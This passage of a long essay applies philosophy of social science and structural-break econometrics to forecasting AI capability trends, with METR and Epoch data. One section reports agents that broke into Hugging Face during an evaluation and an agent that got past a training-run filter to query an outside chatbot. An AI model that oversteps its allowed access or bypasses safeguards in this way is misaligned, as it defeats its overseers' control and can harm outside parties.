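A vague enough theory can fit any outcome. Sutton's claim avoids this problem, because a breakthrough built on hand-written rules would have counted against it. But it included no date for reasoning models, so a forecaster could have fully accepted it without expecting them in 2024.

Bhaskar also conjectured that crises make hidden social structures easier to see, giving social scientists a little of what physicists get from experiments. He pointed to the mass unemployment of the 1930s, which prompted John Maynard Keynes to develop a new economic theory and made other economists ready to accept it. The conjecture is plausible, but Bhaskar supported it with only a few cases, and crises also lead people to adopt bad theories. Forecasters face a further problem, because a structure may already be changing by the time a crisis makes it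 visible.

### Regularities in open systems

In his early books, Bhaskar claimed that there is a radical asymmetry between explaining the past and predicting the future. The international relations scholar Heikki Patomäki rejects this claim in *Praxis, Politics and the Future* and describes how Bhaskar moved away from it. By 1986 Bhaskar wrote only that well-grounded explanations of future events are rare, and by 1993 that some future possibilities are closer and more likely than others. Patomäki thinks that some retreat of this kind was unavoidable, because people act to affect the future, and a social science that allowed no claims about it could not guide them.

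Patomäki draws on several writers who treat openness as a matter of degree. The economist Tony Lawson uses the term "demi-regularities" for partial patterns that hold with some probability in a particular place and period. He notes, for example, that women look after children more often than men do, and that unemployment in Western industrial countries was higher in the 1990s than in the 1960s. Lawson doesn't regard such patterns as explanations, and he wants researchers to move quickly from noticing them to finding the structures behind them. On this view, a steady rise in AI benchmark scores is a reason to investigate what produces it.

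Organisations also create regularity deliberately. A railway company uses timetables, training and penalties to make its trains run predictably, although no natural law makes them do so. Berth Danermark and his co-authors call such an arrangement a pseudo-closed system. Özel goes further and argues that economists, whose theories assume closed systems, have repeatedly helped to reshape the world to fit those theories. One of his cases comes from Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products and firms destroy old ones. Large corporations made this unruly process routine by setting up research and development departments.

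Trends in AI continue partly because people work to maintain them. Companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead, and they hire researchers to deliver the next improvement on schedule. This gives a forecaster a better reason to extend a trend than the shape of the curve alone. But the trend could also end if these people decide to stop maintaining it.

Patomäki writes scenarios, or accounts of what could happen given present structures, and revises their probabilities as events unfold. He uses a partial analogy between the present and the decades before 1914 to construct three groups of scenarios. The first describes growing rivalry among great powers, the second the creation of democratic global economic institutions, and the third the effects of nuclear or climate catastrophe. He judges that the financial crisis of 2008–9 and the response to it made the first somewhat more likely.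 However, he had no numerical probabilities to revise, and others cannot easily check his judgement without knowing beforehand which events would have counted against the scenario. Patomäki concedes that his warning of a growing risk of military catastrophe would have to be more precise to serve as a prediction.

### Whether predictions can still test a theory

Bhaskar also argued that because social scientists cannot create closed systems, they have no decisive tests and must choose between theories on grounds that are "explanatory and non-predictive". The premise is reasonable. One failed prediction about an open system rarely refutes a theory, because a defender can always blame some outside influence. But the conclusion does not follow, because a test can be informative without being decisive.

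The atmosphere, for example, is an open system, and nobody can deduce whether it will rain in Leeds next Thursday. Weather forecasters give a probability instead, and anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Forecasters have used such checks to improve steadily. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Meteorologists could not have known this if they could learn nothing about their models from predictions.

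The same method can compare two theories of society. Suppose that theory A gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, theory B gives each a 40% chance, and seven of them happen. The result favours A over B by a factor of

(0.7/0.4)^7 × (0.3/0.6)^3 ≈ 6.3

Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should now favour A by about six to one, even though the system was open throughout and no single event decided between them. Bhaskar himself observed that scientists usually have to decide which of two theories to prefer, not whether to accept one in isolation. Predictive records can help them make that choice.

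A defender of Bhaskar could reply that the atmosphere obeys fixed physical laws and does not produce new kinds of weather. Epidemics are a better test, because people change their behaviour and viruses evolve. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, 1,000 new cases lead to about 5,060 new cases in the fourth round of infection. If people stay at home and the figure falls to 0.8, the fourth round has about 410. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will behave as well as the biology of the virus.

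Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models that forecast deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Two-thirds of the models were more accurate than a simple baseline, and a combination of many models was the most consistently accurate. But errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead. So forecasts could be usefully tested even in a system that included human decisions, and the tests also showed how quickly the forecasts became less accurate.

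These examples refute the claim that openness rules out predictive tests, but they do not show that long-range AI forecasts are any good. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, and the COVID-19 forecasters could check theirs every week. Someone who predicts the date of AGI can check the prediction only once, possibly decades later. A good record under one set of mechanisms may also mean little after those mechanisms change, a problem statisticians have studied in detail.

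### How open AI development is

Some parts of AI development are nearly closed. When developers train a language model, they measure its loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss by training much smaller models and fitting the curve

L = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast was accurate. OpenAI had trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, and this plays the same role as pumping the air out of the tube. If the developers had changed the method halfway through, the curve would have given them no reason to expect the same result.

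Even in the laboratory, the system becomes more open as one moves from a model's loss to its abilities. The same report discusses a test of whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

Outside the laboratory, forecasting AI progress also requires predicting how much investors will spend, what governments will allow and what a few executives will decide. Training curves don't contain this information, so a forecaster can be almost certain how a planned training run would turn out and still not know whether it will take place.

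OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 show the difference. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

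A longer interruption followed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It gave no end date, saying only that it would resume when it was confident of its additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) added that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October.

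Nobody could have predicted these pauses from a chart of benchmark scores, even though progress in AI capability helped cause them. The agents had to be quite capable to break into a company at all. In Bhaskar's terms, competition between developers tends to speed up training, and dangerous incidents tend to slow it down. Both tendencies can be real and growing at the same time, and a forecaster can't work out just from knowing about them which will be stronger next year.

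The first pause probably had little effect on the overall trend. Epoch AI (September 2026), in a data insight on the frontier of its capabilities index, puts recent growth at about 14 points a year. At that rate, a two-week halt to all progress would reduce growth by only about half a point, and other companies did not halt. Reuters (September 2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, reported the launch of a rival model on 22 September. A two-week interruption matters a great deal for a forecast of the month of a particular release but hardly at all for a forecast of the decade in which AGI arrives. A pause of unknown length, or one that spread to every leading developer, could matter more.

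The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also makes forecasting harder, because public benchmark tables mostly record models that companies choose to release or submit for testing. If companies begin to hold back their best models, the published trend will flatten even if research continues at the same speed. A forecaster would have to know about those decisions to interpret the data correctly.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

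People, unlike comets, respond to predictions about themselves. Patomäki notes that forecasters often want this response. Environmental warnings, for instance, led governments to set up ministries and sign treaties. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a prediction of rapid progress attracts the investment that makes it possible.

AI companies' forecasts can make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set March 2028 as the company's target date for an automated AI researcher. Publishing the target may make the outcome more likely, because it gives the company's staff and suppliers a goal to work towards. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry, and he called on developers to coordinate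 the pace of progress. If they do, the trend he described will not continue unchanged.

This does not make accurate public forecasts impossible. Suppose that a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and that warnings make people more careful, so that publishing a probability p reduces the true probability to

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If a forecaster publishes 60%, the probability falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong, but a published forecast of 40% is right because the probability is then 40%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast and the outcome stays within fixed bounds.

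The condition fails if, for example, a government bans a technology as soon as the published risk reaches 50%, and the ban cuts the risk from 70% to 10%. No published figure can then be correct, because a forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 70%, while a forecast of 50% or more brings it down to 10%. The same problem arises with the computer that prints the opposite of whatever it predicts. Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react, which is usually harder to estimate than the original risk.

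Reactions to a forecast also make it difficult to judge afterwards. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die of COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything to control it. The government imposed a lockdown a week later. Critics could not refute the estimate by citing the lower death toll, because people had acted to control the virus. But they could check the estimate's assumptions, such as how quickly the virus spread and what proportion of infected people died. Someone who doubts a forecast of rapid AI take-off can do the same by measuring how much AI systems speed up researchers now, without waiting to see whether take-off happens.

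## What a break in a trend does to a statistical forecast

A structural break is a point in a data series where the relation that generates the data changes, in either its parameters or its form. Economists have studied breaks closely because wars, recessions and policy changes repeatedly make their models inaccurate. Much of what they have learned applies to trends in AI.

### What the error bars leave out

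The usual way to fit exponential growth is to take logarithms, which turn a constant growth rate into a straight line. The model is

ln y = a + bt + e

where y is the quantity at time t, a sets the level of the line, b is its slope and e is random noise. The doubling time is ln 2 / b. A forecaster estimates a and b from past data, extends the line and draws a band around it that should contain, say, 95% of future values.

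The band allows for noise and, in careful work, for errors in the estimates of a and b. It does not allow for a and b changing next year, because the model treats them as constants. More data make the band narrower without making that assumption safer. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) points out that even if economists knew a model's parameters exactly, a possible break at the moment of forecasting would leave them with a set of forecast distributions. A single band represents only one of these. To widen it sensibly, a forecaster has to judge how likely a break is and how large it might be, and the scatter of past data around the line doesn't show either.

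### Shifts in level, slope and form

In a level shift, a changes and b does not. Suppose researchers find a trick that doubles what every later model can do, but progress then continues at its old pace. The old forecast is too low by a factor of two at every later date. If the doubling time is seven months, the forecaster expects every later milestone seven months too late.

When a trend's slope changes, the forecast error grows with time. Suppose a forecaster has fitted a doubling time of seven months and the true one has just become four, which is roughly the change that METR suspected in its time horizons. After 12 months the forecast is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times the starting value, while the true value is 2^(12/4), or 8 times. After 24 months the forecast is 10.8 times the starting value and the true value is 64 times. The ratio of the true value to the forecast doubles about every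 nine months, so if the top of the error band were twice the forecast, the true value would exceed it after about nine months and stay above it. The forecaster would also expect the 64-fold increase to take 42 months instead of 24.

The form of the curve can change too. Growth that looks exponential may follow an S-shaped logistic curve, whose growth rate is b(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. When y is at 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start, and noise can easily hide the difference. By the time y reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved. Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 70 months. Something would have to interrupt such growth, but it would have risen above any exponential trend long before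 then.

In the logistic case, the process followed one equation throughout, and only someone who had fitted an exponential would see a break. Whether a series has a break therefore depends partly on the model a forecaster compares it with.

### Which breaks do most damage

In the late 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of forecasting for economies that sometimes shift abruptly. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) defines forecast failure as a forecast performing significantly worse than the forecaster expected.

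A wrong model alone does not usually make forecasts less accurate than their past errors would suggest. Suppose ice cream sales depend on temperature and price, and a shopkeeper's model leaves out price. Her forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but she can already see how inaccurate they are from past data. As long as prices keep varying around the same average, her forecasts will not be consistently too high or too low.

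The most harmful change is what Clements and Hendry call a location shift, a change in the average around which a quantity varies. If average sales double because a school opens next door, the shopkeeper's forecasts will stay too low until she revises the average. If the average stays the same and all the other parameters change, her errors grow, but her forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In a growing series, the average growth rate can shift, as when a doubling time falls from seven months to four.

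Castle and colleagues show that even someone who knew the exact process behind the past data would fail to forecast accurately after a location shift. Many economic models are especially vulnerable because they pull each forecast back towards a long-run average. If unemployment used to average 5% and now averages 8%, such a model will keep wrongly predicting a fall. Hendry notes in *Seeing into the Future* that in a stationary world, where such averages stay fixed, one can prove that models containing relevant causes outperform models without any. That proof no longer holds after a location shift, and a crude rule such as "next quarter will be like this one" may do better than a well-founded theory.

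The methods that recover fastest after a break rely on the latest observations. A forecaster can add the most recent error to the next forecast, which economists call intercept correction, or replace the model's long-run averages with the latest values, which is a form of differencing. Castle and colleagues tried both on British economic growth between 2008 and mid-2011, using models estimated on data up to 2007. For annual growth, a model based only on past growth had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points, which intercept correction reduced to 0.98. A larger model that also used inflation and interest rates had a typical error of 2.04 points, which differencing reduced to 1.14. Repeating the last growth rate gave an error of 1.61 points, so correcting the simpler model worked better than replacing it with that rule.

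The same methods made forecasts worse when the series had not shifted. British unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8% after output fell by 6%, and standard models forecast it well. Intercept correction increased one model's typical error from 0.90 to 1.10 points. The recession broke one series but left another almost undisturbed, so a break in one measure of AI progress would not show that the others had broken too.

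Castle and colleagues compare these corrections to insurance, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. The corrections add error even when the trend has not broken, and the added error grows steeply with the length of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster ignores the fitted line and extends the growth between the last two monthly observations. If each observation has independent noise of typical size s around the true line, the typical error is √6 × s, or about 2.4s, for a forecast one month ahead and about 18s for a forecast one year ahead. All the British tests were for one period ahead, so their success is weak evidence for using such methods to forecast AI timelines, which usually requires forecasting several years ahead.

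A forecaster also has to decide whether a break has happened. When only the latest observation departs from the trend, it could be the start of a new trend or a measurement error. Castle and colleagues point out that the two look identical at first but require opposite corrections. For example, when an AI model scores far above the trend, a forecaster should raise later forecasts if the trend has shifted, but ignore the score if the test was faulty.

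### How much of the past to use

After a suspected break, a forecaster could keep fitting the whole series or use only recent data. A longer series averages out more noise, but it also contains more observations from before the break.

The earlier example, in which the doubling time falls from seven months to four, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a forecaster has monthly data for the two years before the break and the six months after it, and the observations typically scatter by half a doubling around the true trend. A line through all the data gives a doubling time of about 6.5 months on average, with a 95% interval from about 5.7 to 7.4, which excludes the true value of four. A line through only the data since the break gives four months on average, but the slope is more than nine times as uncertain. The interval then runs from about 2.3 months to 15, which includes the old value of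 seven, so it is too wide to show that the trend has changed.

Smoothing methods can keep old data while giving more weight to recent data, which is better than a sharp cut-off. *SynForecast* (2026) compared how well three methods forecast the last 18 months of 300 artificial monthly series, with and without a sudden jump in level. A neural network that saw only the previous 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but did badly when the jump fell inside its window. A smoothing method that used the whole history lost only a little accuracy when the jump was at least six months old. The experiment covered only jumps in level. A change of slope is harder to detect because it moves the data very little at first.

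Formal tests for breaks are of limited help. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) observes that many failures came from changes lasting only a short part of the sample, so a test that requires problems to last for half the sample will miss them. A clear result can also mislead. According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), forecast errors may grow because random shocks have become larger, in which case the forecaster need not abandon the model.

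### When people respond to the change

Some breaks happen because people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas used this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to criticise how governments relied on statistical models. One of his targets was the Phillips curve, a relation in past data between higher inflation and lower unemployment. Many economists had inferred from this that a government could permanently increase employment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

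Lucas argued that the relation depended on what people expected. In a simplified version of his model,

output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above normal, because firms mistake some of the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. While inflation keeps varying around 2%, an economist will find a stable relation between inflation and output and can forecast well with it. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears. The economist could not have predicted this from the old relation, however well it fitted, because all the data came from a period when people expected 2%.

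Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique. It applies whenever people base their decisions on the rules they expect to face, so it could affect AI forecasts. Suppose that test scores have risen steadily with the computation used in training, and a government then requires a licence for any training run above a certain size. Developers would have a reason to spend more on whatever the rule did not cover, such as computation used while a model is answering. A forecaster who applied the old relation to the smaller training runs would predict scores that were too low.

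Lucas thought that short-term forecasters would continue to succeed despite his argument, since they already ignored most data from before 1947 and adjusted their models after recent errors. He represented this practice with a model whose parameters drift slightly at random in each period. In such a model, forecasts for the next few months can be accurate even though the uncertainty about the long run has no limit. A method's good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead would therefore be poor evidence that it can predict AI progress in the 2030s.

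The Lucas critique covers only some of the ways an AI forecast can fail. In a footnote, Lucas distinguished technological change from people's adaptation to new rules, and suggested that random drift probably described technological change well. A better training method can break a trend without any change in policy or expectations, although companies may then move money and staff towards it, which is the kind of response Lucas had in mind. He also allowed that if a new policy is a clear rule that everyone understands, an economist may be able to predict how people will respond, but only with a model of how they make decisions, not just a curve fitted to the results of past ones.

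### Which quantity stays on trend

Past data can also support incompatible forecasts when nobody's behaviour has changed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with his "new riddle of induction" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). He invented the word "grue" for green things examined before some future date and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two claims make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

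Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial only because of the language we start with. We have to mention a date to define it, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention a date to define "green". He thought we rightly prefer "green" because people have used it in many more predictions, which makes it better entrenched. This explains how people choose between the two hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions based on "green" will come true.

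Forecasters face a version of the riddle without any strange words. Suppose that for six years the time horizon of leading models has doubled every seven months, while the computation used to train them has grown fourfold a year. The data fit the hypothesis that the horizon doubles every seven months as well as they fit the hypothesis that it grows about 3.3-fold for every fourfold increase in computation. If the growth in computation then falls to twofold a year, the first hypothesis predicts that the horizon will grow 3.3-fold in the next year, and the second predicts about 1.8-fold. The past trend gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, because computation grew at a constant rate throughout the six years.

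Goodman's solution doesn't help here, since "month" and "computation" are both well-established concepts. The forecaster needs cases in which one varies without the other, such as models trained in the same month with different amounts of computation. If the larger models had much longer horizons, that would favour the second hypothesis. Spending or the number of researchers might still explain the trend better than either month or computation. Popper told forecasters to name the conditions that keep a trend going, but as Goodman's riddle shows, they cannot identify those conditions from the trend alone.

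### Jumps that come from the measure

Sometimes a series appears to break because of how researchers measure it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI model must get every one right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50. A model with p = 0.90 succeeds about 0.5% of the time, one with p = 0.95 about 8%, one with p = 0.98 about 36%, and one with p = 0.99 about 60%. A forecaster who saw only the success rates of the first and last models would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly, even if accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

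In 2022 and 2023, researchers disputed whether language models gain some abilities in unpredictable jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps came from the choice of measure. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises their argument with a measure of the form x^n, which can seem to jump when researchers test only a few models, even though x does not.

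Defenders of emergence answered that a smooth measure can be the wrong one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model knows anything about the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the same researchers' conclusion that abilities emerge when a model's training loss reaches a tipping point, and that using continuous measures does not remove this tipping point.

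The dispute is open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that a change of measure makes the jumps disappear and cites tasks such as modular arithmetic as counterexamples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer's side is clearly right that some measures can make gradual improvement look like a jump, as the 50-step task shows, but that doesn't mean every jump has that cause.

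For a forecaster, it matters more whether anyone could have predicted the jump. Someone who had measured accuracy on single steps and knew the task had 50 of them could have predicted that a modest further improvement would raise the success rate to 60%. The prediction would fail if models learned to notice and correct their own mistakes, because one wrong step would then no longer ruin the task. The jump is still real for a company that needs all 50 steps done, even if it gives a false impression of how the model improved.

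### Curves with breaks built in

A forecaster can also fit a curve that allows for breaks. The curve that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss was a power law plus a constant. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several such lines with a bend between each and the next. With one bend, it is

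y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the amount of data or computation, a is the error that remains however large x gets, and b sets the height of the curve. The curve bends at x = d. It falls with slope c₀ well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and with slope c₀ + c₁ well above d. A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

The researchers fitted this curve and four simpler ones to smaller training runs and compared the curves' predictions for larger runs. Theirs was the most accurate on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the best of the simpler curves was the most accurate on 14% and 10%. But in most of their examples the runs used for fitting already included a bend, so the results mainly show how well the curve extrapolates after a bend has appeared in the data.

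Caballero and colleagues trained small models to do four-digit addition, using different numbers of training examples. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples, but they needed runs with at least 720 to predict the later results accurately. Even with simulated, noise-free data, they needed points up to at least 415. They conclude that if a break is sharp enough and far enough beyond the available data, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.

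The formula shows why earlier data can give some warning of a gradual break but almost none of a sharp one. When c₁ = 1 and x = d/2, halfway to the break, the last factor has already lowered the reducible part of the error by a third if the break is gradual (f = 1). If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the reduction is about 0.01%, which no realistic experiment could detect.

Data from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it, although Caballero and colleagues found cases in which the earlier data helped because only one later point was available. Producing points from beyond the break takes money, so the largest AI companies may see a change coming before outsiders can. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most standard methods give no range of uncertainty, so even these companies would usually get only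 a single best curve from them.

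## AI capability trends before and after reasoning models

Reasoning models gave developers a second way to improve language models, besides training larger ones on more data. If the new method accelerated AI progress, measures of AI capability should have begun to rise faster around the release of o1-preview in September 2024.

### Doubling times by period

To calculate a doubling time, METR first estimates a time horizon for each model, typically from about eight attempts at each task. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against release date, using only the models that set a record when they came out. The slope depends heavily on which years the line covers. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its original tasks and its enlarged suite. The figure for the enlarged suite since 2019 relies on old estimates for models from before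 2023.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means that the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, while one of 89 days means about 17-fold.

The new tasks account for some of this acceleration. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. But the doubling time also falls to 109 days on the original tasks. The acceleration was less certain on those tasks because METR's interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. The enlarged suite narrowed the interval to 107 to 161 days, below the long-run figure.

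In March 2026 METR corrected an error in the first stage. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This hardly changes the trend, since a reduction that grew steadily from nothing to 20% over two years would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 92. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results with data up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

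The three periods overlap, so these figures cannot show when a break occurred. The doubling time would also shorten with later starting years if progress had been speeding up gradually since 2019. To tell a break from a gradual acceleration, a forecaster has to fit a trend line whose slope can change and see where it changes.

### A breakpoint before the first reasoning model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a line to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

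score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. For example, on a benchmark with D = 1.5 and a = 2, GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, should score about 55%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 91%.

The researchers estimated these numbers together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. They used no release dates or computing power figures in this step, so a trend in C over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption about growth.

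Ho and colleagues then fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and estimated from the data that the break between them came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. They also fitted a conversion from C to METR's time horizon, which implies that the horizon doubled about every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it. These doubling times are close to METR's own figures.

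The acceleration is dated to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. If that date is right, something other than public reasoning models caused the acceleration, because no one had released such a model yet.

The date could easily be wrong by a few months. If the two fitted lines have to meet at the breakpoint, a jump in capability in September would move the breakpoint earlier, because the later line would start higher and, extended backwards, meet the earlier line at an earlier date. With these slopes, a jump of 0.14 units would be enough to shift the break from September to April. A jump of that size is plausible, since OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 0.19 units above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model.

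In the year before the break, capability rose only from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1.67 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, according to the scores that Ho and colleagues list. That slow year flattens the trend line before the break, and some of the later acceleration may have been a recovery from the slowdown.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was not a reasoning model. Its capability score was 2.09, 0.42 units higher than that of Claude 3 Opus a year earlier, so progress without the new method was only a little faster than the old rate. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out less than two months later and scored 2.51. On these few data points, reasoning models account for most of the acceleration. But companies had by then moved money and staff to reasoning models, so GPT-4.5 may understate what the older approach could have achieved with their full attention.

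### How soon anyone could tell

A forecaster who knew nothing about reasoning models would still have predicted AI capability fairly well for a year. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose the date to be as unfavourable to the forecast as possible, since every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The error would have kept growing after the first year.

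The first public sign of a change in METR's data came in March 2025, about six months after o1-preview, when Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Later measurements of single models were too imprecise to settle the question. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the improvement on-trend. The top of that interval is just over double the estimate. Trends with doubling times of seven and four months take about ten months to move that far apart, so a single measurement this imprecise could fit both for most of a year. METR's table with the 89-day figure appeared 16 months after o1-preview.

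Ho and colleagues tested how soon their statistical method could detect an acceleration, using simulated data in which they knew when it began. The method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up and the scores were moderately noisy. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

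The method also raised many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one in five of the periods observed contained a real acceleration and the method always found it, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it together with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

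The method would also have narrowly missed the actual break. The researchers counted an acceleration only if the rate at least doubled, and their estimate for 2024 was 1.95 times. Even if the rate had exactly doubled, an unbiased estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time. Readers of OpenAI's o1-preview announcement knew about the new method long before the statistics could confirm its effect, though not how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

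### Separate curves for the old method and the new

Even if reasoning models sped up progress, the faster rate may not continue. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth does. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. They placed the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in June 2025.

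Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying language model can do:

horizon = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning)

Here g₁ and g₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time. For models without reasoning, the last factor is one. In this account, the older approach was running out of improvements when reasoning models arrived, and reasoning then sustained total growth. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Their combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

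On the error measure Ge and colleagues use, the single S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they measure error in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the sum of squares, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute horizon adds only 16, even though it is off by a factor of two. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so errors of the same ratio count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, that they tested their curves on the data they were fitted to, and that their two-part model has more parameters. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

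METR instead objects to S-curves because small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the early part of the curve.

Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In mid-2025 the longest horizons on METR's original tasks ranged from 94 minutes (o3) to 138 minutes (GPT-5), so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of about three to five hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is nearly 12 hours. That estimate uses the enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, but this explains only part of the difference.

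The same result also exceeded the two-part model's forecast. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's figure gives about three and a half hours for February 2026, and Ge and colleagues expected their curve to stay close to METR's until July. Both curves were therefore too low, even allowing for the change of tasks.

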